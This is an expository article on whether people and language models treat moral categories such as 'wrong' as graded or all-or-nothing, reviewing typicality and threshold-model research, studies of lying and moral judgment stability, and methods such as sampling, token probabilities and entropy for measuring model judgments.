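# Do language models grade moral cases as people do, or reduce borderline cases to yes or no?

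## Graded categories in people, and how a model produces a label

Categorization is the sorting of things into kinds, such as birds, furniture or wrong acts. Since the 1970s psychologists have collected evidence that people grade many of these categories. Most English speakers consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and people disagree about whether some borderline objects belong to a category at all. Companies and researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a good deal of this sorting. They may use a model to classify a post as harmful, a request as dangerous, or a character's action in a story as wrong. Do models grade these cases as people do, or reduce the borderline ones to yes or no?

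Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy has stopped eating and will not say why, and one night his mother unlocks his phone and reads his private messages. Asked whether this was wrong, some people would say that she invaded his privacy, and others that any worried parent would do it. A fair number would hesitate, or give one answer today and the other next month. This is a *borderline case*, one on which competent people divide, hesitate or change their minds about whether a label applies. Similar cases can be much easier to judge. Almost everyone would call it wrong if the mother read the messages to find material for blackmail, and almost nobody would if she knocked on his door and asked what the matter was.

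A *verdict* is a single categorical answer, "wrong" or "not wrong". It leaves out almost nothing in the blackmail and door-knock cases, but in the phone case it leaves out that the answer is doubtful. A model has *collapsed* the phone case if it nearly always gives the same verdict, or a score at the far end of a scale.

### Definitions and best examples

The older, classical theory of categories leaves little room for such doubt. It defines a category by a list of conditions. A thing must meet every condition to belong, and all things that do belong equally. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) reviewed the search for such definitions and found hardly any that are undisputed. Even the textbook definition of "bachelor" as an unmarried man is disputed, because it includes the Pope and men who have lived with the same partner for years. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein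 argued in 1953 that "game" is similarly hard to define, since patience involves no competition, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses.

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, had 209 students rate how good an example each item was of its category. The ten categories were all of concrete things (fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing), with 50 to 60 items in each. A rating of 1 meant a very good example, 4 a moderate fit, and 7 a very poor fit or not a member at all. In the instructions, Rosch explained that some reds are redder than others, and that a retriever is more of a "doggy dog" than a Pekinese. She also told the students to ignore how much they liked each item, because a person may prefer to own the Pekinese.

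The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher in every category. The averages of students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at .92 or higher. Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave a 1 to the item with the best average. Laurence and Margolis reproduce some fruit ratings from an earlier study by Rosch that used the same kind of scale. Apple scored 1.3, plum 2.3, fig 4.7 and olive 6.2. Ratings like these also predict how quickly and accurately people judge whether an item belongs to a category. People confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes with typical items. Researchers have since tested language models on Rosch's lists.

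All of this is hard to reconcile with the classical theory. If every fruit meets the same definition, no fruit should be a better example of a fruit than another.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of the ratings. They had 400 students list the attributes of objects, 20 from each of six categories, with a minute and a half per object. In four of the categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two, none was. Some of the shared attributes did little to distinguish the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread. Rosch and Mervis describe the pattern of overlap among members as AB, BC, CD, DE, in which each item shares something with a neighbour but the first and last share nothing. Wittgenstein had called this *family resemblance*. To measure it, Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute one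 point for every member of the category that had it, then scored each item by adding up the points of its attributes. The items with high scores were generally the ones that raters had called good examples.

Laurence and Margolis show how to score resemblance with a small calculation. Suppose the features of a bird are that it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. A robin has all six, a vulture has two and a chicken has one. A common measure of similarity subtracts the number of unshared features from the number of shared ones, which gives the robin 6, the vulture −2 and the chicken −4. All three are birds, so the cut-off for being a bird has to lie below −4.

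*Prototype theory* holds that people carry something like this feature list in their heads, as a summary of what the members of a category tend to be like, and admit a new thing if it resembles the summary enough. *Exemplar theory* explains the same ratings by proposing that people remember individual birds and compare a new animal with those memories. On this theory, a robin gets a high rating because it resembles so many of the remembered birds. *Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) tested a model of each kind against typicality ratings for 12 everyday concepts, and the exemplar model predicted them better. Which theory is right hardly matters for borderline cases, because both make membership depend on similarity, which comes in degrees.

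### Typicality is not degree of membership

*Typicality* is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. *Graded membership* is belonging to a category to a degree. The two can differ, since a penguin is a poor example of a bird but still fully a bird. Rosch's scale doesn't distinguish them at its far end, where a 7 may mean either a very poor example or not an example at all.

To measure category membership directly, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to judge 540 pairs, answering yes or no to whether, for example, an apple is a fruit. The students answered again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated typicality. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they stood by those answers. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and many changed their answer the second time.

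*A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) reports from the same data that 52% of students called a parachute a vehicle, and 30% changed their answer between the sessions. (Everyone called a car a vehicle, and nobody called an apartment one.) Nobody would have switched if each student had held a firm view, and about half would have switched if every student had answered at random each time with a 52% chance of saying yes (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.50). The observed 30% lies between these, which suggests a mixture of firm views and chance. The items as a whole show the same mixture. At the most contested level of typicality, 36% of answers went against the majority, while the rate at which students contradicted their own earlier answers peaked at 22%.

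For this reason Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, warns against treating the share of people who say yes as the degree to which something belongs to a category. If 60% of a sample call chess a sport, it does not follow that chess is a sport to degree 0.6. Each person might be unsure and lean slightly towards yes, or 60% might be certain that it is a sport and 40% certain that it is not. The same goes for a poll about the mother and the phone.

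Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, raised a more awkward problem when they repeated Rosch's procedure with sharply defined categories: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People graded those too. They rated 8 a better even number than 34 and were quicker to confirm good examples than poor ones. In a third experiment, when asked directly, a new group said that being an odd number was not a matter of degree, but then gave graded ratings of odd numbers.

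A typicality effect alone does not prove graded membership, because the effect also occurs in categories whose membership has no degrees. Laurence and Margolis suggest that typicality ratings may reflect how many of the usual signs of a category an item shows. For example, grey hair and glasses are signs of a grandmother, but people know that having them does not make someone a grandmother.

The later paper *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* reports that some adults classify 798 as odd, even with no time limit and even when they can state the rule. A sizeable minority also believe that 400 is more even than 798. Resemblance seems to affect people's judgments even when they know a definition that would settle the question. Graded ratings still do not show that membership comes in degrees, since 798 is even whatever anyone thinks. Because people can waver even over a category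 with a sharp boundary, neither a spread of ratings nor a divided vote is enough on its own to show whether "wrong" is a category like "fruit" or one like "odd number".

### The threshold model

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and category membership come from different mental processes, because robins and penguins are equally birds but not equally typical. Hampton replies that two measures can depend on one quantity and still behave differently. For example, a teacher can use essay marks both to award grades and to decide who passes, so students with marks of 55 and 90 can get different grades even though both pass. In Hampton's account, the underlying quantity is similarity to the category. Typicality rises with similarity across the whole range, while membership stays at zero at first, rises through a borderline region and then stays at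 one. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to the category to be full members, but robins are more similar and therefore more typical.

The rule for a single decision is simple: say yes if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Hampton draws the climb as a cumulative normal curve, the running total of a bell curve. Verheyen and colleagues write it as a logistic function, which has nearly the same shape. They take it from the Rasch model, a formula that test designers use to relate a candidate's ability to the difficulty of a question:

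P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(s − θ)))

Here *s* is the similarity of the item to the category, *θ* (theta) is the threshold of the person who judges, and *α* (alpha) sets how steep the curve is. An item exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of a yes. With α at 1.7, an item one unit above the threshold gets a yes 85% of the time, and an item one unit below gets one 15% of the time. As α grows, the curve approaches a step, where the person says yes to everything above the threshold and no to everything below.

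A group's judgments can form a smooth curve even if no member wavers. For example, ten people might judge whether various acts are wrong. Each act is rated from 0 to 10 by its similarity to clear cases of wrongdoing, and each person has a sharp threshold on that scale for calling an act wrong. One person's threshold is 3, two people's is 4, four people's is 5, two people's is 6 and one person's is 7. The table compares the share of this group who would call an act wrong with the share in a group whose members all have the same threshold, and with the logistic formula.

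| Similarity of the act | Ten different sharp thresholds | Everyone's threshold at 5 | Logistic curve (θ = 5, α = 1.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 3.5 | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| 4.5 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 5.5 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 6.5 | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| 7.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

If the case of the mother and the phone is at 5.5, seven people call the act wrong, three do not, and all ten are certain. The last column could equally describe ten identical people who each waver and say "wrong" seven times in ten. We can't tell these groups apart from one poll, but we can by polling the same people again. Nobody in the group with sharp thresholds would change their answer, while about 42% of the waverers would (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

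Verheyen and colleagues had 250 students in Leuven answer yes or no to whether 24 items belonged to each of eight categories, among them fruits, tools, sciences and sports. From those answers alone, they estimated how strongly each item belonged to its category. The estimates correlated at between .94 and .98 with typicality ratings from 40 other students, which is good evidence that one dimension underlies both kinds of judgment. They then fitted a version of the model in which all the students shared one threshold for answering yes. It predicted that people would contradict themselves as often as they disagreed with others, but McCloskey and Glucksberg had found that they do so less often, so people do have different thresholds. Students who were strict about one category also tended slightly to be strict about others, though the highest correlation, between furniture and tools, was only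 .34.

The fit is not perfect. In an earlier reanalysis of McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton found a strong threshold curve, but some items strayed from it systematically, partly because raters did not know them well or associated them with the category for irrelevant reasons. The formula also does not explain why two people disagree. Hampton suggests that people who disagree about whether chess is a sport may be picturing different things, such as a world championship and a board game with the children. One may think of sport as competition and the other as physical exertion. Or they may agree on all of that and differ in how broadly they use the word.

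People could disagree about the mother in each of these ways. One person might imagine a quick glance at the screen, and another an hour of reading. One might think mainly of privacy, and another of a parent's duty. A single scale of similarity works well for fruit and furniture, but it is less safe to assume one for an act that has strong reasons on both sides, and the studies above tested no moral categories.

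### How a language model arrives at a label

A language model handles text as *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word or part of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

In this formula, *z* is the logit of a token, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or developer chooses. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text and starts again.

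Suppose someone describes the mother and the phone to a model, asks whether she acted wrongly, and demands one word, yes or no. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 0.85 higher than the logit for "no", and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.70. It rises to 0.85 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.2, and falls to 0.60 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the most probable token every time, so the answer is always "yes".

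With only two options, the softmax is the same logistic curve as in the threshold model, with the difference between the logits in place of the distance from the threshold and 1/T in place of the steepness. The resemblance is only mathematical. When 70% of people answer "wrong", that share reflects a mixture of firm disagreement between people and wavering within them. A model's probability of 0.70 comes from one network and one prompt, and it describes how often a random draw will produce the word "wrong". Researchers have to compare the two figures to find out whether the model's probability also tracks how people divide on the case.

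The example also shows that a verdict can hide a grade. At a temperature near zero, the user sees "yes" a hundred times out of a hundred, although the network's own output was 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no". The last step discarded the gradation. A different model might give "yes" a probability of 0.999 at a temperature of 1, and its answers would look much the same to the user. In that case the last step had almost nothing to discard, so any loss of gradation happened earlier.

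Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has reasoned that the mother betrayed her son's trust, it is almost certain to answer "yes". If seven runs in ten reach that conclusion and three reach the opposite one, the model will give its final answer a high probability in all ten. The split is visible only if someone asks the same question many times and counts the answers.

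The logits come from training, which has two broad stages. In *pre-training*, the developer adjusts the network to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, so that its probabilities come to reflect what people tend to write after a given passage. *Post-training* is everything after that. Typically the developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, then rewards it for answers that human raters or other models prefer, or that pass an automatic check. Post-training makes the model follow instructions such as "answer in one word", and it also changes which answers the model favours and how strongly. Because it alters the network itself, no setting can restore the earlier logits, whereas temperature only rescales the probabilities during sampling, and anyone with access to that setting can change it back.

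## Are human moral categories graded?

The experiments on fruit, furniture and vehicles don't show whether people sort moral cases in the same way. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) made an early attempt to find out in *Prototype Semantics*. They asked whether the English word "lie", which looks easy to define, applies to some statements only to a degree.

### The word "lie"

Coleman and Kay proposed that a full-blown lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. They wrote a short story for each of the eight combinations of present and absent elements. They gave the stories to 71 native speakers of American English and kept the answers of 67. For each story, people chose between "lie", "not a lie" and "can't say", then marked how sure they were that others would agree. Coleman and Kay combined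 the two answers into one score, from 7 (a lie, very sure) through 4 (can't say) to 1 (not a lie, very sure).

The story with all three elements scored by far the highest, and the story with none scored by far the lowest. A more demanding prediction was that removing an element would always lower the score. The eight stories form 19 pairs in which one story has every element of the other and at least one more. In all 19 pairs, most people gave the fuller story the higher score, and in 18 the result was significant at the .01 level. The speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then whether the statement was false.

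Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, repeated the study with translated and lightly adapted stories. These are the average scores from 102 Indonesian speakers:

| Story | False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man who has eaten a cake denies it | yes | yes | yes | 6.89 |
| A guest politely praises a party that nobody enjoyed | yes | yes | no | 5.25 |
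| A boy off to play video games tells his mother he is going past a shop, which has in fact moved | yes | no | yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | yes | no | no | 4.59 |
| A girl pretends to be ill before a test, and turns out to be ill | no | yes | yes | 3.27 |
| A woman avoids saying that she saw her ex-boyfriend by mentioning, truthfully, that he has been ill | no | no | yes | 3.22 |
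| A man with a football ticket calls in sick, and turns out to be sick | no | yes | no | 1.63 |
| A chess player truthfully says who moved a piece | no | no | no | 1.24 |

All 19 comparisons match the predictions in these averages too, though the smallest gap is only 0.05. The order of importance is different. Averaged over the four pairs of stories that differ in a single element, falsity adds 3.1 points, intention 1.4 and belief 0.7. The girl who turned out to be ill scored between 4.67 and 5.95 in earlier studies in other languages, so most of those speakers leaned towards calling her a liar, while Indonesians leaned the other way. According to Adha's dissertation, Arabic speakers in Mecca ranked the elements as Americans did, and a small Japanese study put falsity first and intention last. Speakers of different languages all seem to grade lies, but they disagree about which cases are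 borderline.

The scores are weaker evidence for graded membership than they look. People reported how sure they were that *others* would agree, so someone with a sharp definition of lying could still give the girl a 5 because they expected disagreement. There was also only one story for each combination of the three elements, and the plots differ in other ways too. One Indonesian respondent said the nurse's lie had a "fatal effect", which is irrelevant to whether she was lying. "Lie" is also not a purely moral word, since the guest at the party may well have told a lie and done nothing wrong.

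Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, asked for yes-or-no answers instead. In one of their stories, Samantha believes that her colleague Allen is taking an extra coffee break, but she tells the boss that he is meeting a client. In stories like this, people said 90% of the time that the speaker had lied if the statement was false, and 59% of the time if it happened to be true. They also took longer to decide when it was true (1.5 seconds on average, against 1.3). Haste does not explain the split, because when a new group had to think for at least thirty seconds, 94% called the false statement a lie and 58% called the true one a lie.

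Turri and Turri describe four ways to explain results like this 58% share, which looks like a borderline case, and only one of them involves a prototype. Perhaps a lie has to be false, and some people answer yes only to acknowledge that Samantha thought she was lying. Perhaps falsity is irrelevant to lying, but the experiment draws people's attention to it. Or people may have several concepts of lying, each of which could be sharp. The choice of answers also affects the result. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people could say either that the speaker tried to lie and did, or that he tried and only thought he had, and just 10% counted a true statement as an actual lie. Turri and Turri still think the prototype explanation may be the best supported.

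Cooney later found a similar gradient for a subtler kind of deception, in which a speaker misleads through what a sentence presupposes. For example, someone with no sister could mislead by saying "my sister is ill," which presupposes that they have one. Native English speakers rated how much of a lie each such statement was, and their ratings formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

### Two accounts of how people judge something wrong

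McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose a general theory that would make these results unsurprising. They argue that judging an act means sorting it as right, wrong or morally irrelevant, and that people do this with the same mental process they use to sort anything else. On this view, moral sorting is a skill that becomes habitual with practice, and people condemn the blackmailing mother quickly and reliably because they have condemned many similar acts before. The phone case resembles some acts they have learned to call wrong and others they have learned to call caring. If the theory is right, moral categories should show the same signs of gradation as the categories of fruit and furniture.

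The *dyadic theory* of morality is more specific about what people compare an act with. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that people have a mental template of a dyad, or pair, of minds, one that acts intentionally and one that suffers. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, describe the template as an intentional agent who causes damage to a vulnerable victim. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes this template as a prototype. People compare a norm-breaking act with the prototype, and the closer the match, the more robust the judgment.

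The blackmail case fits the template well, since a mother deliberately harms a boy who depends on her. The phone case fits it only in part. The mother acts deliberately and the boy is vulnerable, but she means to protect him, and people may disagree about whether he was harmed. The theory can therefore explain why the case is hard and why people differ over it.

Schein and Gray also hold that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how much negative emotion it provokes and how much harm they perceive in it. Condemnation then comes in degrees, but these may only be degrees of severity. Most people think murder is worse than shoplifting and that both are wrong, just as a robin and a penguin are both birds. *Representations of moral violations* similarly distinguishes whether wallet theft belongs to the category of moral violations from which features people associate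 with it once it does. A rater could give an act a low condemnation score because they think it is mildly but definitely wrong, or because they doubt that it is wrong. Only the second would make it a borderline case. The theory is also hard to test with ratings of harm alone. If harm is whatever the observer perceives, someone who has already decided that an act is wrong may see more harm in it as a result.

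### A boundary that moves

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's moral judgments depend on the acts they have recently seen, which should not happen if people judge by a fixed definition. In the study, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments.

A separate group of several hundred people had rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each experiment should go ahead. Levari and colleagues used the average ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ethical proposal, volunteers would list the cities they would most like to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

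For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third throughout. For the others, it was a third for the first 96 trials, then fell in steps to about 4%. By the end, this second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the first group rejected them about as often as before. In the threshold model, this means the second group's threshold for "unethical" had dropped.

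Levari and colleagues found the same effect when they asked people whether dots were blue and whether faces were threatening. The effect with dots persisted even when they warned people in advance, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. They did not try those variations on the ethics task, so the moral result comes from a single experiment at one university. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page lists the paper as a candidate for replication and includes a call for collaborators.

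The experiment is good evidence that people judge ethical cases partly by comparison with other cases. It is weaker evidence for a blurred boundary, because a sharp boundary can move too. A student might have been certain about every proposal and still have drawn the line in a different place by the end.

### The case for sharp categories

Some people hold moral rules that do not allow for degrees. Suppose someone believes that it is always wrong to read another person's private messages without permission. For this person, the phone case is not borderline. The mother acted wrongly because she read her son's messages without his permission. His refusal to eat may excuse her, or make the wrong a small one, but it does not make the act only partly wrong. The same person might still rate the act 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, because the scale offers no other way to express the excuse. People likewise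 graded odd numbers even though they had said that being odd was not a matter of degree.

People may hesitate over a moral case even if every act is either wrong or not wrong. Most people would have to think about whether 1,001 is a prime number, a group would probably divide, and some of its members might give a different answer next month. Yet 1,001 is definitely not prime, because it is 7 × 11 × 13. Someone who believes that every act is either wrong or not wrong can likewise say that the question about the mother has a definite answer that is hard to find. A survey can't refute this, but it can show that people's *judgments* waver, and those judgments are what we compare with a model's answers.

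The need for a yes-or-no verdict does not show that the judgment behind it has only two values. A criminal court has to convict or acquit, but it convicts when the evidence passes a certain standard of proof, and evidence comes in degrees. After a conviction, the judge usually sets the sentence according to how serious the crime was. There is still a practical argument for sharp boundaries in law and sport, because courts have to reach verdicts and referees have to allow or disallow goals. Levari and colleagues themselves say that what counts as a felony should not depend on which other cases a police officer has seen lately.

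The most important objection for comparisons with models is Hampton's point about chess, that a group may split over a case even though none of its members has any doubt. To find out whether moral disagreement is like that, researchers have to ask the same person about the same case again.

### Asking the same person again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did this with decisions about kidney transplants. In the second of its two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They read descriptions of two patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The 60 pairs in each session included six that appeared twice every session, with the order of the patients and of their features shuffled. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial.

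Answers to the most divisive pair of patients split 53 to 47. One patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, had an elderly dependant and was underweight. The other would gain 20 years, had waited 3, had no elderly dependants, would be able to work twice as many hours and was obese. On average, people gave their own usual answer to this pair 86% of the time, compared with 86% and 88% for the other two controversial pairs and at least 99% for each of the three easy pairs. People also took longer over the controversial pairs. Few of the reversals can have been accidental, because a message asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

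As with the parachute, the result for the divisive pair lies between the 100% that firm views would produce and the roughly 60% that chance would, though here it is closer to 100%. From the published averages, we estimate that two answers to this pair would differ about half the time if they came from different people and about a fifth of the time if they came from the same person.

This complicates any comparison with a model. If twenty people each answer the divisive question once, they will split nearly in half, but one typical person who answers it twenty times will give their less usual answer only about three times. A model that nearly always gives the same answer is therefore much closer to a single person than to a group.

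Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with 404 people who completed between three and five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less steady when the features pulled in different directions. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using a formula very like the threshold model:

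ln( P(choose A) / P(choose B) ) = Σ β (A − B)

The sum runs over the features. For each feature, *A* and *B* are the two patients' values and *β* (beta) is the weight this person gives it. When the sum is zero, the pair lies on the person's boundary and the two choices are equally likely. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from the pairs that people saw only once. On the repeated pairs, people changed their answers more often when the pair lay closer to their own boundary.

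We would expect this if individuals, not only groups, have a graded region between yes and no. Part of the link between closeness to the boundary and inconsistency may be automatic, because someone who answers carelessly will be inconsistent and will also get small weights, which put every pair close to the boundary. The simpler comparison, between pairs with few conflicting features and pairs with many, does not depend on the estimated weights, and it supports the same conclusion.

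People sometimes change their answers for reasons other than hesitation. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, which looks more like a change of method. Others varied without a clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

Choosing between two patients also differs from calling an act wrong. The philosophers Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong came closer with dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one group of people to save another. Participants rated whether the person should act, then did so again about a week later. According to Imperfect Cognitions' *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about the results, the two sets of ratings correlated at .66. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% changed enough to alter the verdict, for instance from "should" to no longer "should".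 A yes-or-no question would therefore have missed most of the changes.

Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that people's judgments of such dilemmas were about as stable as their judgments of the more ordinary statements in each of two standard questionnaires about morality. This suggests that people aren't unusually unsure about the dilemmas, even though the dilemmas are extreme.

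## How to tell a graded answer from a collapsed one

People hesitate over cases like the mother and the phone, and they disagree with one another about them. Whether a model seems to have a similar middle ground depends partly on what a researcher counts as its judgment. There are six main options, and the same model can look collapsed under one and graded under another.

### Six ways to read a judgment

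The simplest option is to ask whether the mother acted wrongly and accept only "yes" or "no", but one such answer does not show how close the decision was.

*Repeated sampling*, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, can reveal a split, but the result depends on the temperature. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) drew 15 answers to each of 200 dilemmas at a temperature of 0.4, which turns a 70 to 30 split at a temperature of 1 into 89 to 11. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) drew 20 answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Small samples can also hide a split. A model that answers "no" 18% of the time will still answer "yes" every time in about one of every twenty samples of 15.

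*Token probabilities* give the split between "yes" and "no" directly, without sampling error. However, some companies do not release them, and if a model reasons before answering, they mostly reflect the conclusion it has just written. The permitted answers may also receive very little probability. If a model is likely to begin with "It depends", "yes" might get 0.02 and "no" 0.01. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), an untuned model gave the listed answers almost no probability, so its measured distance from people's answers could hardly exceed 0.5, whatever those answers were. Dividing each probability by their sum turns 0.02 and 0.01 into 0.67 and 0.33, but those figures describe answers the model would rarely give.

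A model that puts nearly all its token probability on one answer may also still have information about how people's answers split. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

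A *numeric rating* can record a degree in one answer. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). But a score near the middle can mean several things.

For a *stated distribution*, the researcher asks the model what percentage of people would call the mother's act wrong. Dillion and colleagues also asked for the average and standard deviation of people's ratings and built a curve from them. Both methods produce an estimate of people's answers, so a model can put the figure at 55% and still give the same verdict every time it is asked for its own. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described people's answers more accurately than they simulated them, while models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the reverse.

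Researchers can also look at a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes between reading the text and producing the logits. They usually train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a label from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model's verdict may not depend on it. High accuracy can also be misleading. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an average of 94% for probes that distinguish moral dilemmas from neutral text. Each probe's score was the best from 16 layers of the network, on about four test examples, so the paper treats the figure only as a sign that the content is easy to decode. Distinguishing a borderline case from a clear one is also harder than distinguishing a dilemma from neutral text.

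### Four things that look like gradation

If a model rates the mother's act in the middle of a scale, or calls it wrong in half of its runs, the result could reflect how wrong the act is, the model's uncertainty, disagreement among people, or just sensitivity to wording.

A middling score from a model, like one from a person, may mean that the act was mildly wrong rather than that the rater was unsure. Researchers can address this by asking separately whether the act was wrong and how serious it was.

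A model's uncertainty is harder to separate from human disagreement. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers read the same probability in both ways. Some take 0.7 as the chance that the model's answer is correct, and others as the share of people who would choose that answer. An even split could mean that both answers are reasonable or that the prediction is unreliable. For example, a model may have excellent evidence that people divide evenly over the mother, but very little evidence about how people judge an unfamiliar custom. Dillion and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their own moral ratings. GPT-5 was less confident where people disagreed more, but its confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average.

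Irrelevant details of a question, such as how the options are labelled, can produce an even split in a model's answers that doesn't reflect a graded judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave Llama 2, a small model from 2023, pairs of outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. If a researcher shuffled which outcome was (B), a model that always chose (B) would split its choices about evenly on every pair, including the easy ones.

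Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, provide a way to detect this. They put each scenario to a model in six forms, made from three templates and two orders of the options, and sampled several answers to each. Their measures use *entropy*, which is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when they divide evenly. If the six forms count equally, the total entropy has two parts:

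entropy of all answers together = average entropy within each form + divergence between forms

Suppose one model answers "wrong" half the time under each of six forms of a question, while another always answers "wrong" under three forms and always "not wrong" under the other three. Both models split evenly overall, with a total entropy of 1 bit. The first model's entropy comes entirely from variation within each form. The second model's comes entirely from differences between forms, so it has collapsed to a single answer under every form, and which answer it gives depends on the form.

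This test works only if the rewording preserves the meaning, because a judgment should change when the facts do. Dillion and colleagues criticise an earlier study because people found its altered scenarios unusually confusing. One of them was "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten".

Researchers also need to know how often a model changes its answer when given the same case again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and that models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of unedited dilemmas, so they treated the effect of the edits as noise. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the 8.3% counts every dilemma on which three runs were not unanimous, which happens more often than one new run departing from the usual answer. If a model splits 90 to 10 on a dilemma, three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but one new run will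 depart from the usual answer only 12% of the time.

### Measures of spread and distance

To compare entropy across questions with different numbers of options, researchers divide it by its maximum:

normalized entropy = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts and *pₖ* is the share of answers that give verdict *k*. With two options, an even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.88, a 95–5 split scores 0.29, and unanimous answers score 0. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed five verdicts, so an even split between two of them would score only 0.43. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are but doesn't show which verdict they favor. If 70% of people call an act wrong and a model does so 30% of the time, the two entropies are equal.

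*Rank correlation* shows whether a model puts cases in the same order as people:

ρ = cov(R, S) / (σ_R σ_S)

*R* and *S* are the cases' ranks in the human and model ratings, *cov* is the covariance of the ranks, and *σ* is their standard deviation. The rank correlation is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. Because it uses only the order, it detects collapse poorly. If people's average ratings of five acts are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and a model rates the first two −4 and the others 4, the rank correlation is 0.87 even though the model gives no intermediate ratings.

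A more direct check is to compare shares. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They compared the proportion of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the proportion of the model's answers that did:

Δ = | P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable) |

*Total variation distance* (TVD) extends this to any number of options:

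TVD = ½ Σ | pₖ − qₖ |

The *p*s are people's shares and the *q*s are the model's. The distance is 0 when all the shares match and 1 when people and the model never choose the same option. With two options, the distance equals Δ.

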